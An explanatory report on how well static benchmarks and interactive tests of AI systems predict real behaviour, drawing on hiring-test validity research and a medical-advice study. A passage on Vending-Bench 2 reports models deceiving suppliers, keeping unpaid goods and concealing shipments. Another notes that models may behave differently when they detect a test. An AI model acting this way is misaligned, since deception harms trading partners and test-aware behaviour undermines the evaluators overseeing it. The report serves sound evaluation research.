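# What live interactive testing reveals about AI systems that static benchmarks miss

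## What are static benchmarks and live interactive tests, and what counts as predicting behaviour?

Developers, governments and independent researchers test artificial intelligence (AI) systems to learn what they can do and how they are likely to behave once people use them. Most of these systems are large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text and respond to written prompts with text, or products built on them. The traditional test is a static benchmark, a fixed set of questions with fixed answers. Every system gets the same questions, regardless of how it responds. A well-known example is MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects. Testers now also use interactive tests, in which each step depends on what the system has just said or done, and adversarial probing, in which people or programs adapt their inputs to trigger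 failures.

People use the resulting scores to decide whether to release, buy or trust a system, which only makes sense if the scores predict something about its later behaviour. How well they predict it is unsettled. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) covers about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 on the limits of benchmarking. In 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation "are only beginning to emerge". Psychologists have worked on the same problem in tests for people for much longer, and most of the useful vocabulary comes from their work.

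### One refund request in four formats

Suppose a customer of an online shop wants to return a water bottle and get the money back.

A tester can turn this into a multiple-choice item that gives the order and the shop's policy, followed by four possible replies, one of them correct. The tester fixes everything in advance except which reply the system picks. *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (Xuan, Song and colleagues, 2026) credits fixed questions with making results comparable and repeatable, and calls for interactive tests to supplement them where interaction is part of the ability being tested. But because the item supplies all the facts, it doesn't test whether the system would have thought to look up the order or check who was writing.

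In a multi-turn conversation, the customer opens with "I'd like to send something back" and the system has to ask for the details. The tester fixes the customer's situation and wishes in advance, but the customer's later messages depend on the system's replies. A test with several turns is not necessarily interactive, as Xuan and colleagues point out, because someone may have written all the prompts beforehand. NIST (2025) used prompts of this kind in one part of a pilot programme, which makes that part a static benchmark as this report uses the term. Some of its preset messages to a meal-planning application began "Ok, thanks" or "Actually, this is what I meant", regardless of what the application had just replied.

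Spreading a task over several turns can change how well models do. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, cite an experiment in which 15 leading models did about 39% worse, in relative terms, when equivalent instructions arrived over several turns instead of all at once. Yue, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Benchmarks*, gave six models 46 short puzzles, each with a hidden explanation. When the models had to answer straight away, all six scored 0%. When they had 20 rounds to ask a judge yes/no questions or try an answer, they solved between 4.3% and 30.4%. The zeros were by design, since the curators kept only puzzles that nobody could solve from the text alone, but the interactive version still separated models that tied on the static one.

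An agentic task is an interactive test in which the system uses tools over many steps to reach a goal. In one task from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a second language model, the user simulator, plays a customer called Mei Davis, following instructions that the tested agent cannot see. She wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop will do only the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The agent has the shop's policy and tools for reading and changing orders. When the conversation ends, a program checks whether the order database matches the single correct final state and whether the agent's messages contained the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The agent gets 1 if both hold and 0 otherwise. The designers set the database, tools, policy, hidden instructions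 and correct outcome in advance, but not the messages or tool calls that lead to the outcome. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can pass even if it issued the return without the customer's explicit confirmation, which the policy requires.

In an adversarial probe, the tester plays a customer who wants a refund that the shop does not owe. The tester fixes little more than the goal in advance and chooses each message based on the last refusal. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that journalists in The Wall Street Journal's newsroom talked an AI shopkeeper into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock. Such a result shows that a failure is possible. Success rates from different probes are hard to compare, even when the procedure is standardised. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that using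 the same procedure is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid measurement.

The choice of format can change the verdict on one and the same product. The NIST pilot covered seven applications from five organisations, as Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, describe. It combined preset prompts with red teaming (adversarial probing by human testers) and field testing, in which people used the applications in realistic settings. NIST published example risk scores for three of the applications, on a scale where 10 is the worst:

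| Application and task | Preset prompts | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, travel planning | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| B, television information without spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| C, meal planning | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

Preset prompts made the travel planner look safer than it did in the field and made the meal planner look much riskier. These results come from three illustrative cases. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, because the red-teaming and field scores include the testers' own impressions. But a gap remains on trained annotators' labels alone, where the meal planner scored 6.30 on preset prompts and 3.56 in the field. The preset prompts were also odd. For example, one requested hamburgers and hot dogs, "the more raw, the better".

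### Two meanings of "live"

Some benchmarks are called "live" because their maintainers keep replacing the questions to limit contamination, which is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Yue and colleagues consider widely used fixed benchmarks such as MMLU prone to contamination and also saturated, meaning that the best models score too close to the top to be distinguished. Keeping the questions secret is another way to limit contamination, and NIST has started an evaluation programme that does this, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

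A "live" test can mean one that is interactive or one whose questions are refreshed. These properties address separate problems, and a test can have either without the other. A test with new or secret questions is still static if every system gets the same questions and no answer affects the next question. An interactive test can be old and public. Yao and colleagues released τ-bench's tasks in 2024, so a newer model may have been trained on them. From here on, "live" means interactive.

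### The model and the system around it

A shop deploys a model inside a scaffold, which is the prompts, tools and software that turn the model into a working system. The scaffold includes the instruction to be polite, the text of the refund policy, the connection to the order database, and the loop that lets the model act, read the result and act again. Two shops can run the same model and get different behaviour because their scaffolds differ.

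*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) used the same scaffold to run 14 models on τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 completed 54% and DeepSeek R1 10%. Because the scaffold was the same, the difference comes from the models, or at least from how well each model suits that scaffold. The scores don't show how either model would perform in an airline's own software. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, also used one scaffold per benchmark and acknowledge that others could give qualitatively different results. NIST instead tested complete applications.

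Comparing static and live tests is complicated because static benchmarks usually test a model rather than the whole system people use. When a static score fails to predict what happens after release, the fixed questions may be to blame, or the tester may have measured something other than the released system.

### Reliability, construct validity and predictive validity

A test's criterion is the later outcome it is meant to predict. For the refund agent, this might be the share of real requests it settles correctly in its first three months. Predictive validity is how closely test scores correlate with the criterion. Measuring it requires both test scores and criterion data for the same systems, and AI testers usually lack the criterion data.

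Two other properties are easier to show than prediction, and people often offer them in its place. One is reliability, which is whether repeating the test would give the same score. In *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025), an AI judge scored treatment plans for 19 rheumatology cases twice. Agreement between the two runs was 0.83 on one scale and 0.77 on the other, where 1 is perfect. Whether either scale tracked the quality of care remained an open question. Caban (2026) argues more generally in *Measurement Without Validity* that raters can agree perfectly about a distorted signal. Low reliability does limit prediction, however. In classical test theory, a test cannot correlate with any outcome more strongly than the square root of the test's reliability, so a test with a reliability of 0.5 can reach a correlation of about 0.71 at best.

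For AI agents, the word also describes how consistently the agent itself performs. Yao and colleagues measure this with pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds at a task in all of k attempts. If it succeeded in c of n trials, the estimate for that task is C(c,k)/C(n,k), the share of groups of k trials that contain only successes. The benchmark score is the average over tasks. In 2024, GPT-4o scored about 61% on the retail tasks for a single attempt (pass^1) and about 25% for eight attempts (pass^8). If it had had the same 61% chance of success on every task, its pass^8 score would have been only about 2%. GPT-4o must therefore have succeeded reliably on some tasks and rarely or inconsistently on others, which can't be seen from the 61% score alone.

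Construct validity is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) takes the idea from the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl, who in 1955 tied it to attributes that nobody can measure directly. Customer service skill is such an attribute. Caban reports that agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in one evaluation, plausibly because τ-bench checks the final database, which should be unchanged when the right response is to refuse. If the leaderboard uses the same tasks, a do-nothing agent would have beaten GPT-5, which scored 30%. Rabanser and colleagues cite a finding that 24 of the 50 original airline tasks contained errors, and they dropped all 24.

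Static benchmarks are no better documented. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found widespread gaps in construct validity. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, citing that review, report that 21.7% of the benchmarks did not define what they were supposed to measure, and only 16.0% came with any statistical test of their own properties.

A test may have construct validity and still predict poorly. A medical exam can be a fair measure of medical knowledge, yet *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) summarises work where high scores on exam benchmarks did not predict performance on real clinical records. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from an international network of government testing bodies, also warns that a model may behave differently when cues suggest it is being tested.

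### What a correlation means in practice

Researchers usually express predictive validity as a correlation, r, which is 0 when scores and outcomes have no linear relation and 1 when they line up perfectly. The number is hard to picture, so it helps to translate it. Take everyone who scored in the top half on the test. What share will also land in the top half on the criterion? If scores and outcomes together follow a normal distribution (the bell curve, in two dimensions), the answer is

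share = 0.5 + arcsin(r)/π

The formula can be derived geometrically. If the test score X and the outcome Y are both on a standard scale with mean 0, then Y = rX + √(1−r²)·Z, where Z is everything unrelated to X. A plot of X against Z is a round cloud of points, so every direction from the centre is equally likely. The top half of scorers occupy a half-circle, an angle of π. Those among them whose outcome is also above average occupy an angle of π/2 + arcsin(r). Dividing the second angle by the first gives the formula.

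The share is about 64% for r = 0.42 and about 56% for r = 0.19, compared with 50% for a coin toss. With 100 candidates, that means 32 or 28 good picks out of 50, compared with 25 by chance. Research on hiring reports correlations of about 0.42 for structured interviews (job-based questions set in advance, answers scored on a fixed scale) and about 0.19 for unstructured ones. A share of 80% would require a correlation of about 0.81.

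AI testing adds two difficulties. First, hiring studies can draw on thousands of people, while an AI comparison often covers only a dozen or so models. With 14 models, an observed correlation of 0.42 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.14 to 0.78, which is too wide to tell us much. Second, a correlation describes only relative standing. If every model does exactly 30 percentage points worse with real customers than in the test, the correlation is still 1, even though the test scores greatly overstate how well every model performs.

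### Which outcome to predict

All of this assumes a chosen criterion, and choosing one for AI systems is difficult. A shop wants its refund agent to be helpful to customers, settle most requests correctly, and never do anything disastrous. A test may predict how often the agent settles requests correctly but be useless for predicting the other two.

Helpfulness depends on the person and on the course of the conversation. NIST argues that field testing can show "whether, how often, and for whom" an interaction did good or harm. Scores for doing good and avoiding harm can differ even within a single benchmark. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues ran ten models through 48,540 simulated conversations and found that the models showed the desirable behaviours in 68.7% of evaluations but avoided the listed harms in only 53.1%.

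Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on customer-service and general-assistant tasks, running each task five times. Accuracy rose considerably in newer models, but consistency from run to run improved little, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. In the customer-service tasks, the most common rule violation was a wrong charge or refund. The researchers left safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging would hide rare, severe cases.

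Those cases are also the hardest to catch. Rabanser and colleagues kept 26 customer-service tasks, and running each one five times produces 130 conversations. If an agent does something disastrous in one conversation out of 1,000, at random, there is an 88% chance that it happens in none of the 130. A shop with 100,000 conversations a month would see about 100 such failures in that month.

Sometimes a test's score leaves out behaviour that was visible during the test. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* puts a model in charge of a simulated vending-machine business for a year and scores it on the final bank balance. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the simulation includes awkward suppliers and customers who demand refunds. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428, well ahead of Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5. All three deceived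 their suppliers. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, Opus 5.5 invented price histories, and Grok 4.7 followed a written policy of concealing duplicate shipments. The scoring doesn't penalise any of this, and keeping unpaid-for stock presumably raises the balance.

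## Which hiring tests predict job performance, and does the evidence carry over to AI?

Psychologists began checking hiring tests against later job performance in the first decade of the twentieth century. *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) summarizes 85 years of this work in a table of 19 selection methods, which became a standard reference. The table's figures come from meta-analyses, which pool the correlations from many studies. Those studies typically measured job performance by supervisors' ratings, though some used production or sales records.

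Work samples had the highest correlation with job performance, at 0.54. General mental ability tests (intelligence tests) and structured interviews were both at 0.51, followed by written job knowledge tests at 0.48, unstructured interviews at 0.38 and handwriting analysis at 0.02. Schmidt and Hunter still treated mental ability tests as the primary hiring tool because they are cheap, suit applicants who have never done the job, and had been examined in thousands of studies, compared with 89 for the structured interview. The 0.51 for mental ability tests came from a US Department of Labor study of more than 32,000 employees in 515 jobs, and it applies to jobs of medium complexity. The correlation was 0.58 for professional and managerial jobs and 0.23 for completely unskilled ones.

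In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared these figures with the revised estimates they had published in 2022, and reported newer evidence on two of the methods. The last column below gives the low end of the spread around each 2022 estimate. The method would predict job performance less well than that in about one setting in ten.

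| Selection method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Later update | Low end across settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interviews | 0.51 | 0.42 | | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge tests | 0.48 | 0.40 | | 0.23 |
| Biodata, empirically keyed | 0.35 | 0.38 | | 0.26 |
| Work samples | 0.54 | 0.33 | | 0.21 |
| General mental ability tests | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Assessment centres | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
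| Unstructured interviews | 0.38 | 0.19 | | −0.01 |

Biodata questionnaires ask about a person's past. An "empirically keyed" questionnaire weights each answer by how well it predicted performance in earlier data. At an assessment centre, assessors rate candidates, mostly for management jobs, on simulated tasks.

Structured interviews now have the highest average validity, but it ranges from 0.18 to 0.66 across the middle 80% of settings. A cautious employer might prefer biodata, which has a slightly lower average but a higher low end. Sackett and colleagues suggest several reasons for the spread. Tests with the same label can be quite different, and some employers design theirs more carefully than others. Assessment centres, for instance, predict better when psychologists and managers assess together than when either group assesses alone. Researchers also differ in what they count as overall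 performance, and often don't report what they counted.

Even modest correlations can be worth money. Schmidt and Hunter calculate the yearly gain per person hired by multiplying the increase in validity by the standard deviation of performance in dollars and the average standardised test score of those hired. They put the standard deviation at 40% of salary or more, which is at least $16,000 for a $40,000 job. If an employer filling such a job hires the top-scoring half of applicants (average standardised score about 0.8), switching from unstructured to structured interviews would gain it about $2,900 per hire per year, using the 2022 validity values.

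### Range restriction and the correction that went wrong

The figure for mental ability tests fell mainly because of how earlier reviewers had handled range restriction, the weakening of a correlation when the cases compared are much alike. An employer sees the later performance of only the people it hires. If it chose them for their high test scores, those scores are close together and can't explain much of the difference in their work. The correlation among employees is therefore lower than the correlation among all applicants, which is the one an employer needs.

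The simplest correction is the one that psychologists call Thorndike's Case II, after a 1949 textbook. Let r be the correlation among the people hired, and let U be the standard deviation of applicants' test scores divided by that of the people hired. The estimated correlation among all applicants is

R = U·r / √(1 + r²(U² − 1))

The formula assumes that the same straight line links scores to performance for hired and rejected applicants, with the same scatter around it. If the variance of performance among the people hired is set to 1, test scores account for r² of it and everything else for 1 − r². Among all applicants, the variance of scores is U² times as large, so the part of the performance variance that scores account for grows to U²r², while the rest stays at 1 − r². The scores' share of the new total is therefore U²r²/(U²r² + 1 − r²). R is the square root of that share, which rearranges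 into the formula.

Suppose a test correlates at 0.25 with performance among employees. If the standard deviation of scores is 10 among applicants and 7 among employees, their ratio, U, is 1.43 and the corrected correlation is 0.35. If the employees' standard deviation is 9, U is 1.11 and the corrected correlation is 0.28.

So the answer depends heavily on U, and most studies lack the data to calculate it. In a predictive study, researchers test applicants and later measure the performance of those who were hired. In a concurrent study, they test current employees, so they have no applicants' scores. About 80% of the studies in these meta-analyses are concurrent. Reviewers had averaged U over the studies that reported it, generally predictive ones, and applied that average to all the studies.

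Sackett and colleagues argue that this overcorrected the concurrent studies, often by a lot, because the employers in those studies had chosen their staff by some other means. If an employer hired the top half of applicants on a different test that correlates at 0.5 with the one under study, and scores follow a normal distribution, the spread of scores on the test under study would shrink by only about 8%. Hiring only the top tenth would shrink it by about 11%. In the example above, correcting such a study as if the spread had shrunk by 30% gives 0.35 instead of 0.28. Where Sackett and colleagues had no sound basis for estimating U, they made no correction, because they preferred underestimating to overclaiming, an approach they call conservative estimation.

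Sackett and colleagues kept the other standard correction, which adjusts for unreliable performance ratings. Two supervisors who rate the same employee often disagree, which lowers any correlation with their ratings, so researchers divide the observed correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability. Sackett and colleagues first used a reliability of 0.60 for every method. In newer data, the reliability was 0.46 for managerial jobs. This change alone raised the estimate for assessment centres from 0.29 to 0.33, although they predicted supervisors' actual ratings no better than before.

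### Why work samples and mental ability tests fell

Overcorrection for range restriction can't explain the drop for work samples from 0.54 to 0.33, because Schmidt and Hunter had no data with which to correct their figures for work samples or job knowledge tests.

The better explanation is that the old evidence was poor. In *A meta-analysis of work sample test validity*, Roth and colleagues (2005) reviewed the earlier literature with stricter rules about which studies to count. They found an observed correlation of 0.26, or 0.33 after correcting for noise in the measures of job performance. The 1984 meta-analysis behind the 0.54 did not list its studies. An influential 1974 review counted written job knowledge tests as work samples, and many of the correlations in that review came from studies that compared only the top and bottom thirds of scorers, which stretches the range and inflates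 the result.

In other old studies, the person who judged the employee's performance had also run the work sample or knew its result. Roth and colleagues pooled six such contaminated correlations separately, and they averaged 0.69. Only one of the correlations in the cleaner studies came from job applicants, so the 0.33 mostly describes people who already had the job and had less reason to try to impress.

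The validity estimate for mental ability tests has fallen again since the 2022 revision. The data behind the old estimate were at least 50 years old. A conference paper that Sackett and colleagues cite pooled 113 studies from this century and found an observed correlation of 0.16, or 0.23 after corrections. The journal article *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* covers 153 samples and 40,740 people and also reports an observed correlation of 0.16. The conference paper suggests that the estimate fell because manufacturing jobs dominated the older data, while performance today includes more teamwork and other things that depend less on mental ability. If that is right, changes in the work can make a validity estimate out of date even if the test stays the same.

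The 2022 values make mental ability tests much less important in practice. Leaving mental ability out of a battery of six tests would have cut its validity from 0.66 to 0.46 with the old values, but cuts it from 0.61 to 0.56 with the new ones. *Insights From an Updated Personnel Selection Meta-Analytic Matrix* (2024) also concludes that leaving these tests out generally has little or no effect on validity.

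### Signs, samples and live formats

In 1968 the psychologists Wernimont and Campbell argued that employers should collect samples of the behaviour itself instead of using tests as signs of an underlying disposition (recounted in Smith, 1991, *Work Samples as Measures of Performance*). An intelligence score is a sign that someone may become a good mechanic, whereas repairing a gearbox is a sample of a mechanic's work. An interviewer can also collect samples indirectly, by asking about specific things the candidate has done. The distinction fits the new ranking well, since the five methods that Sackett and colleagues now place at the top (structured interviews, job knowledge tests, biodata, work samples and assessment centres) are all specific to the job.

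Two studies in Smith's review show that work-sample tests vary in how well they predict measures of job performance, even when they closely resemble the job. In 1972, Campion had maintenance mechanics install pulleys, repair a gearbox, align a motor and fit a bushing. Their results correlated significantly with supervisors' ratings, while none of the written tests they took did. In 1971, Inskeep reported on three tests for sewing machine operators that closely copied the steps of making shirts. Their correlations with piece-rate earnings were −0.02, −0.06 and −0.08, though Smith suspects that earnings were a bad measure of performance.

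Hough and Oswald (2023), in *Revisiting predictor–criterion construct congruence*, argue that a test's validity depends mostly on whether it measures the same thing as the performance measure it is meant to predict. For example, a test of judgement in interpersonal situations predicted performance at medical schools focused on patient care but not at those focused on basic science. They also report a 2022 meta-analysis that fits their view less well, which found that matching narrow mental abilities to the tasks of a job had no substantial effect on validity.

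The advantage of structured interviews also depends on the outcome being predicted. In *The Validity of Employment Interviews*, McDaniel, Whetzel and colleagues (1994) pooled 245 correlations covering 86,311 people and found that validity varied with the interview's content, how it was run and the outcome. Structured interviews predicted job performance clearly better than unstructured ones, but the two kinds predicted performance in training about equally well, with validities of 0.34 and 0.36. Schmidt and Hunter took their interview figures from this work.

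These results do not show that a test predicts job performance better because it is live. The unstructured interview ranks last in the table, though it is probably the most interactive method there, since the interviewer can follow up on anything the candidate says. A structured interview is also face to face, but its questions and scoring are set beforehand, so in its strictest form it resembles a static test with open answers. The closest human equivalent of a static benchmark is the written job knowledge test, which ranks above the work sample (0.40 versus 0.33).

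That last comparison is shaky. In a 1982 review that Smith summarises, 69% of the correlations between hands-on work samples and job proficiency were 0.40 or higher, compared with 27% for tests of job-related information. Smith also cites 11 studies in which scores on job knowledge tests and work samples had a mean correlation of 0.78. Most people in such studies had presumably learned the job by doing it, so their knowledge and skill went together. A language model can learn what a manual says without doing the work, so there is no reason to expect its knowledge and skill to be as closely linked.

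The hiring evidence supports two fairly narrow claims. Tests about the job tend to predict job performance better than tests of general traits, and interviews with set questions and scoring predict it better than interviews without them.

### The dispute over the revision

Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023) dispute the revision in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, objecting to leaving concurrent studies uncorrected regardless of the test. They write that employees' scores typically spread only about 0.7 times as widely as applicants' scores on mental ability tests, and around 0.9 times as widely on personality tests. They also cite older meta-analyses in which predictive and concurrent studies gave roughly equal observed correlations, which would be surprising if range restriction were much worse in predictive studies. Where applicants' scores are missing, they would estimate the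 spread from national data on applicants and adjust it downwards, which they consider better than assuming no restriction.

Sackett and colleagues accept that range restriction can matter in a concurrent study. In their simulations, it mattered only when the old selection method and the new test correlated above 0.70 and the employer had hired a tenth of applicants or fewer. They find it implausible that the average study meets both conditions.

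In *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025) criticize the ranking itself. The ranking corrects some figures for range restriction but not others, so a gap between two methods may come from the correction. It also mixes methods, such as interviews, with traits, such as mental ability, even though an interview can measure mental ability. Their alternative, considered estimation, would correct for range restriction in the same way for every method, break each method down by the traits it measures, and check how far the results depend on the assumptions. In their reply, *Issues in contrasting conservative and considered estimation*, Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2025) say that conservative estimation is a much narrower principle than the critics think, and that most of the criticisms concern choices other than conservative estimation.

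If the 0.31 for mental ability includes no correction for range restriction, Thorndike's formula with the critics' ratio of 0.7 would raise it to about 0.42, level with structured interviews. The formula is only a rough guide here because it assumes that employers hired on that test alone. But applying the same ratio to the observed 0.16 from this century's studies, after correcting for noisy ratings, gives only about 0.29. The old estimate of 0.51 therefore looks too high for present-day jobs, even on assumptions that favour the critics. Structured interviews outperform unstructured ones in both the old and new estimates, so that finding depends much less on who is right about range restriction.

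A newer meta-analysis is less favorable to interviews in general. *Evaluating interview criterion-related validity for distinct constructs* (Wingate, Bourdage and Steel, 2025) examined how well interviews predict performance when the qualities they measure are analyzed separately. Recruiting News Network's *Are job interviews failing us* (2024) reports that the data covered more than 30,000 people, that interviews explained 9% of the variance in job performance, and that structured and unstructured interviews both had low accuracy. Explaining 9% of the variance means a correlation of 0.30, which lies between the 0.42 and 0.19 in the table, though the three figures are comparable only if the same corrections were applied to each. A correlation of 0.30 is more useful in practice than the 9% suggests, since about 60% of the people who score in the top half would still perform in the top half.

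### From candidates to models

All these coefficients describe differences among many people doing the same job, and AI testers have far fewer cases. Hiring studies were small too, usually with 40 to 70 employees, and their results varied widely. In the late 1970s Schmidt and Hunter showed that most of this variation came from chance and other statistical artefacts, rather than from undetected differences between workplaces, as psychologists had believed for decades. If the true correlation is 0.30, most studies of 55 employees will find a correlation between 0.04 and 0.52, and a comparison of a dozen or so models is noisier still.

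Hiring researchers got around this by pooling hundreds of studies of different people. Pooling helps much less in AI because different studies are likely to include many of the same models. Several models may also come from one developer and share much of their training data and methods, so we learn less from 15 models from three companies than we would from 15 unrelated ones.

The correlation between test scores and performance depends on how widely the models vary. In a study that includes models from several years, the newer ones will do better on almost any test and also in use, so the correlation may be high mainly because of general progress. The old work sample studies similarly got high correlations by leaving out the middle third. A buyer, however, usually chooses among a few recent models with similar scores. If a test correlates at 0.60 with performance across all models, and the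 buyer's shortlist has half the spread of scores, the correlation within the shortlist is only about 0.35.

Sackett and colleagues describe a hiring case with severe range restriction, in which an employer replaces one test with a similar one from another vendor, then tries the new test on staff hired with the old one. Something similar may happen when developers use benchmarks to decide which models to release and testers then try a similar benchmark on the released models. A weak correlation between the new benchmark's scores and those models' performance would not prove that the benchmark is useless.

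A wrong choice also affects more customers when a shop is choosing an AI model. An employer that hires 50 people using a test with a validity of 0.42 gets a mix of good and bad hires, but a shop usually picks one model and uses it in every conversation. If the test had the same validity for AI models, a model drawn at random from the top half of scorers would have a 36% chance of being below average in use.

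The model may also change after the test. If a developer updates it or the shop rewrites the scaffold, the score describes a system the shop no longer uses. The estimate of how well mental ability tests predict job performance held for decades before changes in work seem to have made it outdated. Estimates for AI tests will probably need updating far more often.

Testing AI does have some advantages over testing job applicants. Testers can run a model on the same task thousands of times without it getting tired or remembering the last attempt, which removes most of the random noise from its score. Performance on the job can also be measured much more reliably. Sackett and colleagues cite a study of supermarket cashiers in which the number of items processed per minute had a reliability of 0.80 over one week and 0.95 over four. A shop that logs 100,000 conversations a month can measure common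 outcomes far more precisely than a supervisor can rate an employee.

With safeguards, a shop can also send a random share of real requests to each model, including models with poor test scores. This would eliminate range restriction among the models it tried. Employers rarely do the equivalent, which would mean hiring applicants they would otherwise reject to see how they perform.

Running 14 models 1,000 times each still leaves only 14 points for calculating a correlation between models, and it doesn't fix a faulty test question. But repetition does give a direct estimate of how often one model fails at a given task. For a shop deciding whether a refund agent is good enough, that estimate may be more useful than a correlation, provided the test requests resemble real ones.

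### What carries over

The validity figures for hiring tests don't carry over to AI. The 0.42 validity of structured interviews is no reason to expect the same figure from an interactive test of AI, and the methods could easily rank in a different order for models.

The advice to test the job itself carries over to AI better, because it depends mainly on how much the test overlaps with the outcome. A shop that wants to know how a model handles refunds has good reason to test it on refunds, under the shop's own policy and in its own scaffold. The sewing machine tests suggest that the shop still needs to check the test against actual results.

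The case for structure also applies to AI testing. If every model faces a different tester who asks different things, part of any difference in their scores comes from the testers. An interactive test can limit this without scripting the whole conversation. τ-bench leaves only the route to the outcome open, which makes it more like a structured interview, while free-form red teaming is more like an unstructured one.

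Bobko and colleagues' complaint about mixing up test methods with the traits they measure also applies to AI. A multiple-choice science exam and an agentic shopping task differ in content as well as format, so if the shopping task predicts customer service better, that may be because it is about shopping. To find out whether the live format helps, a tester has to change the format and keep the content the same.

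The test and the criterion also need to come from separate sources. Hiring studies that took both from the same source found an average correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.26 in studies that kept them separate. The same problem could arise if one language model grades both the test and the real conversations, since any quirk in its judgement would raise both scores for the same systems. A milder version occurs when the criterion is just another test. The 1982 review that Smith describes found a median correlation of 0.75 between decision-making exercises and performance in an assessment center. The review warned that figures like this may reflect reliability more than validity. Two agent benchmarks could likewise agree closely with each other while both predict performance with customers poorly.

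## What happens when a model that passes an exam has to help real people?

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a test of medical advice in two formats and kept nearly everything else the same. They gave three language models ten descriptions of people falling ill and asked which conditions might be responsible and what the person should do. Members of the public then answered the same questions about the same cases with help from one of the models.

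### The same cases with and without people

Three doctors wrote the cases and revised them until they agreed on the right course of action for each, using a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions each case suggested, and the researchers merged their lists. In one case, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. The descriptions also include irrelevant details, such as what the student is studying, so readers have to work out what matters.

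The study ran online from August to October 2024 with 1,298 adults in the UK. Bean and colleagues randomly assigned them to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which mostly meant a search engine or the National Health Service website. Participants did up to two cases each, which gave 600 answers per group. An answer about conditions counted as correct if it named at least one on the doctors' list.

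| Model | Alone: names a relevant condition | Alone: picks the right course of action | Talking to a participant: mentions a relevant condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 64.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 48.8% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 55.5% | 73.2% |

On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average, but people using them did so in less than 34.5% of cases. The control group did significantly better than the people using the models. Its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which implies a rate of up to about 48%.

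The differences were smaller for the course of action. The models alone chose correctly in 56.3% of cases. People using them did so in less than 44.2%, which was not significantly different from the control group. Guessing would have been right 20% of the time. So the chatbots made people worse at explaining what might be wrong, but had no detectable effect on how well they chose where to seek care, which probably matters more for their health. With 600 answers per group, the study could have missed a difference of a few percentage points in either direction.

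The scoring may exaggerate the gap in identifying conditions. It did not penalise wrong guesses, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that listed more would have had more chances to match.

### Where the right answer got lost

The models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when they read the full description, but mentioned one in only about 69% when a participant described the case to them. At most about 34% of the participants' final answers included one. The larger drop therefore came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition.

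Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, one for each combination of model and case. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of these. One person with the gallstones case didn't tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Other people asked narrow questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited how useful the model's reply could be.

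The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, the model began with a correct suggestion and then added wrong ones as the participant supplied more details. Another model recommended calling an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency line in the same conversation.

Two conversations about the headache case show how the participant's omissions and the model's mistakes can combine. Both participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and correctly sent the other to emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as an example of inconsistency, but only one participant had said that the headache came on suddenly. A sudden onset is a classic sign of a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain), the condition behind this case. A doctor who hadn't heard about the onset would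 have asked. The symptoms that both participants mentioned can also point to meningitis, so telling someone to lie down was bad advice even without knowing about the sudden onset.

Participants then had to decide which of the model's suggestions to believe. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. In participants' final answers, 38.7% of the conditions were correct. Copying suggestions at random would have given about 34%, so participants could barely tell correct suggestions from incorrect ones. An exam question doesn't test this step, because nobody has to act on the answer.

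### How much comes from the conversation itself?

The participants were describing symptoms they did not have, so the role play may explain some of the drop in performance. Two experiments from 2025 did not ask participants to pretend to be ill. Both used models that developers have since replaced, so their figures may not hold for current models.

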